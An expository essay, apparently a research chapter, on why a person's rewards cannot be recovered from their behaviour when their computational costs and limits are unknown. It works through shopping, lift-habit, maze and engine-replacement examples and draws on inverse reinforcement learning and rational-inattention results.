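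The programs that the shopper did not run also provide information. If they want only good value, comparing tags raises their chance of getting the better pack from 50 to 80 per cent. That is worth 3 pence only if the better pack is worth at least 10 pence more than the other. Dividing would have raised the chance to 100 per cent for another 4 pence. They didn't divide, so the better pack is worth at most 20 pence more. If computation were free, a shopper who wanted only good value would always take the better pack, whether it was worth 1 penny more or 100, so their choices would not give this range.

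Infants seem to make a similar inference about physical effort. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants animations of a character approaching two others. In one experiment, the character jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first, and jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. The two others then stood at equal distances from it on level ground. Across this experiment and two similar ones with ramps and gaps, infants looked for about 27 seconds when the character chose the one it had done less to reach, and about 22 seconds when it chose the other. Longer looking is a standard sign of surprise, so the infants probably expected the character to prefer the one it had worked harder to reach.

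Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants reason in the same way about the mental effort of planning. Mental effort is harder to observe than a jump, and an observer normally has to infer it from the results. If a shopper took the better-value pack on every trip, we could conclude that they had divided price by weight, because no program in M that takes less effort manages this. But if the shelf label gave the price per kilo, the same choices would take almost no effort and would tell us much less about how strongly the shopper cared. The inference therefore depends on how well the observer knows the effort each program takes. An observer who could assume any level of effort could always assume that the choices took almost none.

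### Wanting exactly what was done

The remaining degenerate reward function, R_π, assigns 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to anything else. In the constraint form, it always fits the person's behaviour. The program the person ran must be feasible, since they ran it, and it gets the maximum reward in every situation, so no other program can do better.

In the cost form, R_π can fail. If the lower tag is worth only 1 penny to the shopper, the cost of comparing tags exceeds the gain, and they should take the left pack. Comparing tags is the best program if the lower tag is worth 6 pence or more, and at 15 pence it is the best by a wide margin. The cost form therefore sets a minimum size for this reward but doesn't rule it out.

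Limiting the size of rewards doesn't help either. Suppose every reward must lie between −B and B, and consider separate choices like the shopper's. If two programs choose differently on a fraction d of trips, their average rewards before costs can differ by at most 2Bd. A reward function that gives B for exactly what the person did and −B for anything else gives the person's program this maximum lead over every rival at once. So if any permitted reward function explains the behaviour, this one does too.

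The shopper could plausibly want exactly what they did, since someone short of cash might want to spend as little as possible today. A person who wants value for money and a person who wants the lower price tag would behave the same way here, but they need different advice on one trip in five. On those trips, a shopping app that could divide instantly should recommend the larger pack to the person who wants value and the smaller pack to the person who wants the lower tag.

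Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove a related result for people who acquire costly information before they choose. They assume that the observer knows the cost of every possible way of learning about the situation but nothing about the person's utility function. Any behaviour with a finite cost is then either optimal for some utility function or arbitrarily close to behaviour that is. So when the costs are known, assuming that people are optimal rules out infeasible behaviour, but finite data from a single set of options cannot otherwise refute the assumption.

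Lipnowski and Ravid show that nearly all feasible behaviour is the only best behaviour for some utility function, or very close to it, when more information always takes more effort to acquire, there are at least as many possible situations as actions, and the person has enough flexibility in what to learn. Under these conditions, explaining the behaviour doesn't rely on ties, as it does with the zero reward function. Ties can matter when learning takes no effort. For example, someone who sometimes takes every action in every situation must then be indifferent between all of them.

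Here, some reward function fits almost any behaviour, but many others don't, whereas in Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem every reward function fits. For certain smooth cost functions, Lipnowski and Ravid can recover the utility function up to an amount that is the same for all actions, provided the person takes each action at least some of the time in every situation. With the most common of these cost functions, the value of an action in a situation depends on the logarithm of the ratio of how often the person takes it there to how often they take it overall. The recovery is more precise than in the shopper's case because a person who can learn slightly more or slightly less responds to small changes in the stakes, whereas the shopper has only four programs.

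But the calculation would give an answer even if the assumed costs were wrong. The observer can check for this by watching the same person choose from several sets of options, because under similar conditions the choices from the full set often determine what the person should choose from every smaller set.

### The reward functions that remain

The shopper might also care about both things at once. Let v be the extra value of the better-value pack and k the extra value of the lower tag, both in pence. Comparing tags is then a best program whenever

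- 3v + 5k ≥ 30, so that it is at least as good as taking the left pack;
- v − k ≤ 20, so that it is at least as good as dividing and taking the cheaper pack;
- v + k ≥ −5, so that it is at least as good as dividing and taking the dearer pack.

Many pairs satisfy all three conditions. They include (15, 0), for a shopper who wants only good value, and (0, 15), for one who wants only the lower tag. They also include (−10, 15), for one who wants the lower tag and prefers poor value. Knowing the limits rules out the opposite of every reward function that fits, but it doesn't determine whether the shopper likes or dislikes good value in itself, because good value comes with the lower tag on most trips.

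Once the planner is known, the remaining ambiguity is that of inverse reinforcement learning. For optimal agents, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) attributes it to missing information about the value of being in each state. Those values and the policy would together determine the reward, but the policy alone gives no direct information about them. Observing the person in other environments can help, and favouring simple goals when inferring the reward might too.

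### Goals that perfect rationality would rule out

If the shopper could divide without effort, they would take the small, poor-value pack only if the lower price tag mattered to them at least as much as good value. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would therefore rule out the possibility that the shopper wants only good value. An observer who took the shopper's known limits into account would not. Assuming that people are optimal within known limits thus adds reward functions to those that perfect rationality allows, and one of the additions may be the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly object to revealed preference on the grounds that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail.

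*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates this with a drawing of an agent in a maze. In one scene, the agent goes to a blue star. In another, a blue star and an orange star are both available, and the agent goes to the orange one. In a third, the route to the orange star is harder to find but no longer than before, and the agent goes to the blue star.

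No perfectly rational agent that values only the two stars would take all three paths, because it would have to prefer orange in the second scene and blue in the third. An agent that prefers orange but can look only a limited number of positions ahead would take all three. It fails to find the orange star in the third scene, so choosing blue there doesn't count against the preference it showed earlier. An assistant that knew this could hint at where to turn at the start, as Jacob and colleagues suggest, instead of helping the agent reach the blue star.

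The third scene alone would not reveal the preference, because going to the blue star fits an agent that prefers blue just as well as one that prefers orange but can't find it. The evidence for orange comes from the easier maze. If every move in every maze could have its own reward, a reward for exactly the moves the agent made would again explain all three paths, even if the agent were perfectly rational.

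The way a person fails can be evidence of what they want. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that plan a little, act, and then plan again, and infers their goals even when they backtrack or make mistakes they can't undo. Someone who knows a maze and plans perfectly has no reason to walk down a dead end and come back, unless they enjoy the walk itself. If someone plans only a few steps ahead, turning back at the dead end suggests that their goal is elsewhere.

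## How an unrestricted cost function brings the ambiguity back

We could infer from the shopper's choices how much they wanted good value only because we already knew that comparing price tags cost them 3 pence and dividing cost them 7. We can't observe these costs in a real shopper. If an observer can freely choose the feasible set M and the computation cost c as well as the reward function R, then assuming that people are optimal within their limits rules out nothing. This follows from the definitions alone.

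### Allowing only one feasible program

Suppose the observer may put any programs they like in M. They can then let M contain a single program, the one that produces the observed policy π:

M = {π}.

A bounded-optimal person runs the best program in M. If M contains only one program, that program is the best whatever R is, even after subtracting its cost, because there are no alternatives. The person is therefore bounded-optimal under every reward function, including the zero function and the opposite of their actual reward function.

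The resulting planner returns π for every reward function. This is the indifferent planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that every reward function fits the behaviour, so their theorem also holds under bounded optimality. Requiring M and c to be the same for every reward function doesn't remove the ambiguity, because here they already are.

Getting the shopper to choose differently in another situation does not refute this choice of M. If we offer them a pound to take the pack with the higher tag, they will presumably do so. But π is a rule for every situation, so it already includes their response to the offer, and one program can produce both choices. The offer therefore doesn't show that the shopper could have run a program that takes that pack without the pound. A policy covers only what the person does in each situation. To determine what else they could have done there, the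 observer needs a further assumption, such as that someone who can do a division at home can also do it in a shop.

Economists who study attention make a similar argument. In their models, a person picks the best of the options they notice, and the observer can't see which options those are. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) points out that any choices can be explained by supposing that the person notices only one option at a time. Such a person never compares two options, so their choices reveal no preference between them. This also works for choices that vary. If someone buys one brand of tea on 80 per cent of trips and another brand on the rest, perhaps they notice only the brand they buy on each trip. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) makes the same point about any pattern of choice probabilities. Both papers recover some of the person's preferences by limiting how attention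 may change from one set of options to another.

A feasible set with one program is an extreme case, but smaller changes to M also matter. With the original programs, if a shopper wants only good value and doesn't divide, the better pack can be worth at most 20 pence more to them. If they can't divide in their head, M contains neither of the dividing programs and this upper limit disappears, so the better pack could be worth 10 pence more to them or 10 pounds more.

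### Exchanging reward for cost

Now suppose that M is fixed and the observer may choose c freely. Start with a reward function R and a cost c that explain the behaviour, and pick any other reward function R′. Define a new cost by

c′(m) = c(m) + V_R′(m) − V_R(m) + k,

where k is the same number for every program. Whatever extra reward a program earns under R′, the new cost takes away again. Substituting c′ into the score gives

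V_R′(m) − c′(m) = V_R(m) − c(m) − k.

Every program's score falls by k, so the best program doesn't change. The k is there only to keep the costs from being negative.

The table applies this to the shopper, with k = 23. The left side shows the original costs, with the better-value pack worth 15 pence more to them. The right side shows the costs from the formula, with that pack worth 15 pence less.

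| Program | Reward, wants good value | Cost | Score | Reward, wants poor value | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left pack | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −7.5 | 8 | −15.5 |
| Compare price tags | 12 | 3 | 9 | −12 | 2 | −14 |
| Divide, take the cheaper per kilo | 15 | 7 | 8 | −15 | 0 | −15 |
| Divide, take the dearer per kilo | 0 | 7 | −7 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

Both shoppers compare price tags, and they rank the other programs the same way. If comparing tags became impossible, both would divide and take the cheaper pack. The gaps between the scores are also identical, so if the shoppers sometimes ran a worse program by mistake, and did so less often the worse it was, their mistakes would follow the same pattern.

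The formula also works for a shopper who wants nothing. Setting R′ to zero and k to 9 gives the four programs costs of 1.5, 0, 1 and 16. This shopper compares tags because doing so takes the least effort. When the costs were known, costly deliberation was evidence that a person wanted something. That argument fails here because the observer cannot tell which programs were costly.

The scores are enough to predict what the shopper will do, however they split into reward and cost. The split matters when somebody else does the computing. A shopping app that does the arithmetic instantly doesn't incur the shopper's costs, so it should consider only the reward. On every trip, it should recommend the better-value pack to one of these shoppers and the worse-value pack to the other. An assistant therefore needs to know how the scores split into reward and cost, which the shoppers' behaviour doesn't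 reveal.

### Multiplying both by the same number

Even an observer who has somehow ruled out exchanges of this kind can't tell how large the rewards and costs are. For any positive number a,

V_aR(m) − a·c(m) = a·[V_R(m) − c(m)],

so multiplying the reward function and the cost by the same number leaves the best program unchanged. A shopper for whom the better pack is worth 15 pence, comparing tags costs 3 and dividing costs 7 behaves exactly like one for whom the figures are 150, 30 and 70.

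An app can advise one person without knowing the scale, since it would recommend the same pack to both of these shoppers, but it needs the scale to weigh one person's wants against another's. Suppose two flatmates share their shopping, and one studies every label while the other takes whatever is nearest. The first may care more about food, or may find labels easier to read. Their behaviour can show at most how large each flatmate's rewards are relative to that flatmate's own effort.

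The same problem affects the exchange rate between computation and reward, which Icard writes as 1/β. If both β and the size of the rewards are unknown, the data can determine only the product of β and the reward.

### A preference that reverses with the default

An observer might accept this but reply that nobody would allow just any cost function. So suppose everyone agrees on the cost formula and the value of β, and only one ingredient is missing.

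Icard describes a formula that researchers in several fields have proposed. It assumes that a person starts from a default policy, π₀, which is what they would do if they spent nothing on deliberation. Moving away from the default takes effort, perhaps because it is an ingrained habit or because it takes thought to find a better action. The cost of following a policy π instead is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

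KL(π‖π₀) = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)].

The divergence comes from information theory. Suppose we record a person's actions in a code that gives the shortest signals to the actions most common under the default, π₀. The divergence is how much longer the messages are, on average, than they would be in a code designed for the person's actual habits, π. It is zero when π and π₀ are the same, and it grows as the person puts more weight on actions that are rare under π₀.

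The person chooses π to maximise

E[R] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π₀).

To find the best policy, consider making one action slightly more likely and another slightly less likely. At the optimum no such shift can help, which means that R(a) − (1/β) · log[π(a)/π₀(a)] must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(βR(a)).

The person therefore takes an action more often if it is more rewarding, and also if it was more likely by default. An observer who wants to work backwards from choices to rewards can compare any two actions a and b:

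β · [R(a) − R(b)] = log[π(a)/π(b)] − log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)].

Suppose an office worker takes the lift on 80 per cent of days and the stairs on the other 20 per cent. The first logarithm is log 4, or 1.386. The second depends on what the worker would do without thinking.

| Default, lift/stairs | β × (reward of lift − reward of stairs) | What the worker wants |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.386 | The lift |
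| 80/20 | 0 | Neither more than the other |
| 95/5 | −1.558 | The stairs |

The worker in the last row prefers the stairs but takes the lift four days out of five, which is the best they can do given the cost of breaking the habit. Taking β as 1, going from 5 per cent stairs to 20 per cent gains them 0.15 × 1.558, or about 0.23, and costs about 0.14. Going from 5 per cent to 50 per cent would gain about 0.70 and cost about 0.83. A sign by the lift reminding people about the stairs would help this worker and annoy the one in the first row. The building's manager could not tell from how often the worker takes the lift which of the two works there.

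The same trick works for every reward function. Given any R, the default

π₀(a) proportional to π(a) · exp(−βR(a))

makes the observed policy optimal. Agreeing on the formula and on β has therefore ruled out no reward functions. This is the exchange of reward for cost in a more respectable form. Replacing a default π₀ with another default π₀′ changes the cost of every policy by exactly as much as adding (1/β) · log[π₀(a)/π₀′(a)] to the reward of each action would change its average reward. A habit of taking the lift and a liking for the lift have the same effect on how often someone takes it.

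If the default gives every action the same probability, π₀ drops out of the formula and leaves

π(a) proportional to exp(βR(a)),

which is Boltzmann rationality, the standard model of noisy choice. An observer who uses that model on the office worker is in the first row of the table, whether or not they have thought about defaults. In effect they have assumed that people who don't think at all choose every action equally often.

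Even with a uniform default, the inferred preference depends on how the observer counts the actions. Suppose the building has eight lifts and one staircase, and the worker uses each lift on 10 per cent of days and the stairs on the other 20 per cent. If the observer counts two actions, lift and stairs, the worker appears to prefer the lift by log 4, or 1.386. If the observer counts nine actions, the worker appears to prefer the stairs to any one of the lifts by log 2, or 0.693.

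There are good arguments for the formula itself. Icard reports that the economists Mattsson and Weibull defend it by requiring that renaming the actions not change the cost, that ruling out more actions never cost less than ruling out fewer, and that the cost of a two-stage choice be the sum of the costs of its stages. Under some technical conditions, only multiples of the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfy these requirements. But the requirements concern the cost of moving from one policy to another, and they do not determine which policy the person starts from or what number multiplies the divergence.

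### Whether real costs are arbitrary

A natural reply is that the observer cannot choose the real costs. A brain has limited hardware, thinking takes time, and neurons use energy. Even a quick check against any one of these facts would rule out many of the explanations above.

For example, the table gives the shopper who wants poor value a cost of zero for dividing if they then take the cheaper pack and 30 pence if they take the dearer one, although the arithmetic is the same. Comparing two price tags also costs them less than not looking. No measure of time or energy would give these figures. An observer could rule out this shopper knowing only that comparing tags takes more effort than grabbing the left pack, because nobody who cares only about value and prefers poor value would then compare them.

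Lipnowski and Ravid rely on such a requirement when they attach costs to what a person learns, so that the same information has the same cost however the person uses it.

Even though reward can be exchanged for cost, an observer can still find one reward function more believable than another, but the reason has to come from what they believed before seeing any choices. Suppose an observer spreads probability over pairs of M and c, and considers c and c′ equally likely. The behaviour then gives them no reason to favour R over R′, so if they favour R, it is because they already thought R more likely. An observer who doesn't consider the two costs equally likely could also favour R because they already found c more plausible than c′.

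This reply is enough to dismiss the strangest account of the shopper, but not to settle the office worker's case, because all three defaults are ordinary. Plenty of people take the lift 95 per cent of the time when they aren't thinking about it, and no fact about neurons or energy makes a default of 80 or 50 per cent more likely for this particular person. Even if the reply excludes bizarre costs, the ordinary ones that remain are enough to reverse the inferred preference.

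Psychologists who like the resource-rational approach have also complained about this freedom, several of them in commentaries on Lieder and Griffiths's paper. Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, call the approach worthwhile but object that it "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". As a result, they write, the limits that researchers assume in one area of cognition often have nothing in common with those they assume in another. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues think that resource rationality can help choose between models with the same limits but can't settle what the limits are. They propose sampling as the limit, meaning that the mind gathers evidence or hypotheses bit by bit and each sample takes time. Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, explains that progress has been slow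 because even the simplest behaviour depends on most of the mind, which makes it hard to isolate and measure any single limit.

Physics does not supply the missing numbers either. One argument for the Kullback–Leibler formula treats a decision as physical work, like squeezing a gas into a smaller box, which gives a definite amount of energy per unit of information. But Icard points out that this amount holds for an ideal gas, and that any real brain or computer will use more. For complicated behaviour, researchers usually count something more abstract instead of energy, such as memory queries or even willpower. An observer who counts seconds may rank two programs differently from one who counts memory queries, and will then infer different rewards from the same choices.

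A more promising defence is to add limits in a particular order. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) describes a procedure that begins with a model of perfectly optimal behaviour. Researchers look for where people depart from the model, add a psychological limit such as finite memory to explain the departure, work out the new optimum, and repeat. He argues that models that assume more rationality are easier to refute, which is a reason to try them first. A researcher who follows this procedure would never begin with M = {π}, which no behaviour could refute.

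But to notice a departure from the optimum, the researcher has to know what the person is trying to do. Psychologists usually do, because they set the task and often pay for correct answers. Outside the laboratory, buying the small, poor-value pack of rice is a departure from the optimum if the shopper wants good value, but not if they want the lower price tag. From the purchase alone, we can't tell whether to add a limit on the shopper's ability to do division or revise the goal we assumed. The procedure constrains the choice of limits once the goal is known, but an observer who is trying to find the goal needs to know the limits first.

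For the reply to work, we therefore have to justify restrictions on M and c without appealing to the choices we want to explain. We could time the shopper on similar sums in a setting where we know what they want, or observe what the office worker does when distracted. The first test assumes that division is as hard in a shop as in a laboratory, and that people who are paid for correct answers want the money. The second assumes that distraction removes deliberation and leaves the habit unchanged. These are still assumptions about how people plan, but they are easier to defend than a direct assumption about whether the worker likes the stairs, and other experiments can test some of them.

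The restrictions don't have to fix every cost. Adding the same amount to the cost of every program changes nothing, and the common scale matters only if somebody needs to know how strongly the person cares. The restrictions do have to rule out rival reward functions under which the person would need different help. One way to get such restrictions is to find something that makes information harder or easier to obtain without changing what the options are worth. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) uses this kind of variation, together with a part of the payoff that the observer already knows, to separate people's tastes from their information costs.

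## Restrictions on costs that make rewards recoverable

The shopper who wanted poor value could match the real shopper's choices because we set a separate cost for each program after seeing what it earned in one shop. If we assume that the costs are the same in a second shop, they have to explain the choices in both, so we have much less freedom in setting them. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some factor (here the shop) does not affect some quantity (here the cost of running a program).

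### The same costs in two shops

Write V_R(m, e) for the average reward that program m earns in environment e. When we exchange R for another reward function R′, the cost of each program has to absorb the difference V_R′(m, e) − V_R(m, e). If costs may not change with the environment, they can absorb it only when it splits into two parts:

V_R′(m, e) − V_R(m, e) = f(m) + g(e).

The cost absorbs f(m), which depends only on the program. The other part, g(e), changes every program's score in an environment by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice of program.

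In the original shop, the pack with the lower price tag was better value on 80 per cent of trips. Suppose that in a second shop it is better value on only half of them. A shopper who wants poor value instead of good value (worth 15 pence) gets 24 pence less reward for comparing tags in the first shop, but only 15 pence less in the second. For the other three programs, the change is the same in both shops. The difference therefore doesn't split, and two shoppers who behaved identically in the first shop behave differently in the second. There, the shopper who wants good value divides and takes the pack that is cheaper per kilo, because this scores 8, compared with 7.5 for taking the left pack and 4.5 for comparing tags. The shopper who wants poor value, with the costs we invented for them, still compares tags, because this scores −9.5 and everything else scores −15 or less.

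This rules out one invented set of costs, but another set might still work. To cover them all, suppose the real shopper compares tags in the first shop and divides in the second. Let v be the extra value of the better pack to them, and let C be the extra cost of dividing rather than comparing tags. In the first shop, dividing would have gained 0.2v, and the shopper didn't think it worth the effort. In the second it gained 0.5v, and they did. So

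0.2v ≤ C ≤ 0.5v,

which is impossible if v is negative. No set of costs can make this shopper want poor value, as long as the costs are the same in both shops. If the shopper also puts a value k on the lower tag, the same steps give 0.2(v − k) ≤ C ≤ 0.5(v − k), so v must be at least as large as k. That rules out the shopper who wants only the lower tag, whom we couldn't exclude earlier even when we knew every cost.

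Some ambiguity remains, because the behaviour also fits a shopper who wants nothing and finds dividing exactly as easy as comparing tags, and multiplying v and C by the same positive number doesn't change the fit. The argument also requires the shopper to behave differently in the two shops. If they compare tags in both, we learn only that C is at least 0.2v and at least 0.5v, which is easy to satisfy if v is negative. The shopper's wants must also stay the same. If they could want low tags in one shop and good value in the other, a reward for doing exactly what they did would fit again.

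### Swapping what the doors lead to

The office worker who takes the lift on 80 per cent of days was a harder case, because an ordinary habit could reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the lift is behind a left-hand door and the stairs are behind a right-hand one. Builders then swap the lift and the stairs, and everyone knows about it. The worker now goes through the left-hand door, and so takes the stairs, on 60 per cent of days.

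Suppose the worker's habit is about doors, so that when they aren't thinking they tend to turn left. The swap reverses the effect of their preference but not the effect of the habit. Let d be the default policy's log-odds for the left door, and let x be β times the reward of the lift minus the reward of the stairs. Then

d + x = log(80/20) = 1.386

d − x = log(60/40) = 0.405,

which gives d = 0.896 and x = 0.490. The worker prefers the lift, and without deliberation would turn left on about 71 per cent of days. Before the swap, x could have been any number at all.

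Now suppose the habit is about the lift, so that a worker who isn't thinking heads for it wherever it is. The swap then reverses the effects of habit and preference together, so the worker should go through the left door on 20 per cent of days, whatever share of the 1.386 is habit. The actual figure is 60 per cent, so a lift habit can't be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. If the worker has a door habit d and a lift habit h, the two equations give d = 0.896 and h + x = 0.490. If h = 0.8, for example, then x = −0.31 and the worker prefers the stairs.

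The swap therefore separates effects tied to the doors from effects tied to the lift. It can identify the preference only if we assume that habits are tied to doors and wants to what is behind them. We can test part of this assumption by having both doors lead to lifts. The worker should then turn left on 71 per cent of days, and any other figure would mean that the habit had changed or that the model was wrong. But a worker with a habit of taking the lift would pass this test too.

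### Whether the person re-optimises

All this assumes that the person works out a new best program when the environment changes. Bounded optimality doesn't require that, because in Russell and Subramanian's definition an agent has one program that does best on average over all the environments it might face.

Suppose the shopper visits the two shops equally often. "Compare tags in the first shop and divide in the second" is then a single program with one average reward and one cost. If the observer may choose each program's cost, they can again replace any R with any R′ by adding the average of V_R′(m, e) − V_R(m, e) over the two shops to that cost. A person with one lifelong program therefore gives the observer only one solved problem, however many shops the observer visits, while someone who re-optimises in each environment gives many.

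We can treat each shop as a separate problem again if we assume that the cost of a lifelong program is the sum of the costs of its parts. The best lifelong program then uses the best part in each shop. The assumption is plausible for unrelated tasks but less so for similar ones, because remembering which shop needs which rule also takes effort.

People often change their habits slowly, and an observer who overlooks this can mistake a habit for a preference. Suppose the better pack is worth 15 pence to a shopper, who learned to compare tags in the first shop and still does so in the second, where tags are no guide to value. An observer who knows the costs and treats this as a fresh decision sees the shopper spend 3 pence of effort on uninformative tags. The observer must then conclude that the shopper likes low price tags for their own sake, by at least 6 pence, since always taking the left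 pack would get the lower tag half the time with no effort. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that one person in a changing environment could replace several people in different ones, but only if that person adapts to the changes.

### What experiments on attention recover

Economists have proved some of the most precise results of this type for people who must spend effort to acquire information. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts from the problem that ordinary choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive. Someone who takes the worse pack may not mind that it is worse, or may not have noticed. Researchers can separate the two better if they know the true situation and record how often people take each action in each situation.

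Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, use such data to test whether apparent mistakes could result from the best use of costly information. The researcher must know what every action is worth to the person in every situation. The cost function may take almost any form, but it must depend only on what the person learns and be the same in every decision problem.

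The test has two parts, which a quiz can illustrate. A question has two equally likely answers, and a correct answer wins £1 in one round and £5 in another. Someone is right 60 per cent of the time for £1 and 80 per cent for £5.

- No Improving Action Switches: given what the person seems to have learned, no other action would have been better. Here, always giving the opposite answer would make them right only 40 or 20 per cent of the time, so they pass.
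- No Improving Attention Cycles: the person couldn't earn more in total by reassigning their levels of attention among the problems. Here they earn 0.6 × £1 + 0.8 × £5 = £4.60, and the reverse assignment would earn £3.80, so they pass again.

A person who was right 80 per cent of the time for £1 and 60 per cent for £5 would fail the second part, and no cost function could explain their choices. For the person who passes, we can also find limits on the cost of the extra attention needed to be right 80 rather than 60 per cent of the time. With a £1 prize, that attention would earn an average of 20 pence more, and it wasn't worth it, so it costs at least 20 pence. With a £5 prize, it would earn £1 more, and it was worth it, so it costs at most £1. Testing more prizes would narrow the range.

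Caplin and Dean (2014), in the working paper of the same title, collected data of this kind in an experiment. In simple cases, subjects adjusted their attention in response to incentives as the theory predicts. This is evidence that people re-optimise when the stakes change, at least in a laboratory where the experimenter announces the stakes. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) restates the theorem and shows that if some cost function that rises with information fits the data, a convex one does too, so such data can't establish whether the true cost is convex.

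These results recover costs from known wants, whereas an observer of values needs to recover the wants. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats both as unknown. His main examples are radars and other sensors, but the mathematics is the same. He turns the two conditions into linear inequalities, and every combination of rewards and costs that satisfies them explains the data equally well. The person must have the same information costs and initial beliefs in every environment, which Krishnamurthy calls a crucial assumption, and there must be at least two environments. With only one, any information cost satisfies the inequalities. The same inequalities apply to someone who gathers evidence step by step and decides when to stop, provided the cost of continuing stays the same.

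In the quiz, suppose a right answer is worth a to the person in the £1 round and b in the £5 round. The conditions require only that neither is negative and that b is at least as large as a. Even without knowing the size of the costs, we can therefore rule out a person who wants to be wrong, because they could have learned the same things at the same cost and then given the other answer. This argument works because the cost depends on what people learn and not on what they do with it, which wasn't true of the costs we invented for the shopper who wanted poor value.

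Someone who wants nothing and has no attention costs also satisfies every inequality. Krishnamurthy warns that the test loses much of its power when neither rewards nor costs are known, and proposes requiring the inequalities to hold by some margin. This excludes the person who wants nothing but few other explanations, because any explanation without ties meets the margin once we multiply its rewards and costs by a large enough number.

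To measure how much people want things, and not just rank their wants, the observer must already know part of the reward. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* shows how this can work. An insurance policy with long and confusing terms illustrates the method. Everyone can see the premium, which changes the payoff in a known way, while a clearer leaflet lowers the cost of finding out what the policy covers. For a given leaflet, the share of people who buy at each premium gives the distribution of the premiums at which people switch between buying and not buying. The moments of this distribution, such as its average and spread, identify both how much people care about the policy's features and the unit cost of information. The method doesn't require a formula for how tastes vary between people, but the leaflet must not change the known part of the payoff.

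*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) uses a more specific cost, proportional to the amount of Shannon information, and lets it differ between people. It assumes that a person's initial beliefs don't depend on how costly information is to them. This assumption could easily fail for insurance, because someone who finds policies hard to read has probably read fewer of them and may start with different beliefs.

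### Choices that affect later choices

The student's choice to rest today affects how much work is left tomorrow, so an observer has to separate what the student gets now from what they expect later. Econometricians study such problems with dynamic discrete choice models, and computer scientists use entropy-regularised models. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of these models predict the same behaviour. In the econometric version, every action has an extra random value each day that only the student sees. In the entropy-regularised version, the student gets a bonus for spreading their choices over several actions, which is equivalent to the Kullback–Leibler cost with a uniform default.

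The two versions differ, however, in what they imply people want. If the office worker takes the stairs on Tuesday, the econometric version implies that they wanted the stairs that day. The other version implies that they preferred the lift as usual, but that always choosing it would have taken too much effort. Kang notes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two. An assistant that removed this effort would be right to send the worker to the lift every day under the second version, but would sometimes be wrong to do so under the econometric one.

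Within either version, adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward leaves the policy unchanged, for any function Φ of the states. This is the advance that the person receives on arriving somewhere and repays on leaving, and computer scientists call it potential shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that this is the only ambiguity if the observer knows the rules of movement, the discount γ and the scale of the noise. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves the same for entropy-regularised models. For any function v that we choose as the value of being in each state, exactly one reward function fits both v and the policy:

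R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

This is because the student has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards to find. In each state, the policy gives only one independent number, the probability of writing. That leaves two numbers free, one for each state.

Econometricians usually remove this freedom by fixing the reward of one action in every state, which they call an anchor. Kang gives the example of a bus operator deciding when to replace engines, a problem that John Rust studied in 1987, with replacement as the anchor. To see how this works, suppose an operator replaces a new engine in 10 per cent of months and a worn one in 50 per cent. An engine that the operator keeps is worn by the next month. Let γ be 0.9 and β be 1, and set the reward for replacing to 0 in both states. Applied to replacing, the formula becomes

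v(new) = 0.9 · v(new) − log 0.1

v(worn) = 0.9 · v(new) − log 0.5,

so v(new) is 23.03 and v(worn) is 21.42. Applied to keeping, it then gives a reward of 3.65 for keeping a new engine and 1.45 for keeping a worn one.

But a worn engine may be harder to remove, so that replacing it costs 3 more. The table compares the two anchors, which both fit the operator's behaviour exactly. The last row shows what each predicts if an improved engine never wore out, so that keeping and replacing a new engine led to the same future.

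| | Replacing costs the same in both states | Replacing a worn engine costs 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping a new engine | 3.65 | 6.35 |
| Reward for keeping a worn engine | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Predicted chance of replacing a new engine that never wears out | 2.5% | 0.2% |

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction on preferences. This is true only as long as we use the rewards to describe behaviour in the environment we have observed. If we use them to make predictions about other environments, the anchor affects those predictions. An accountant may know the price of an engine, but it is harder to name something that is worth the same to a person in every situation. Anchoring the student on resting, for example, would mean assuming that a rest the night before a deadline is as pleasant as any other.

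### What a second environment adds

We could also use the last row of the table to choose between the anchors if we were able to watch the same operator with engines that never wear out. A replacement rate of 2.5 per cent would favour one anchor, and a rate of 0.2 per cent would favour the other.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves that this works for two people who have the same reward function but face different rules of movement or discount the future differently. Each environment has its own set of potentials that can be added to the reward without changing behaviour, so a wrong reward function fits both people's behaviour only if it differs from the true one by a potential that belongs to both sets. The theorem requires the environments to differ enough that only constants belong to both. If they barely meet this condition, small errors in estimating the policies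 can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The theorem also fixes the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh could not do, but only because it assumes that the observer knows β.

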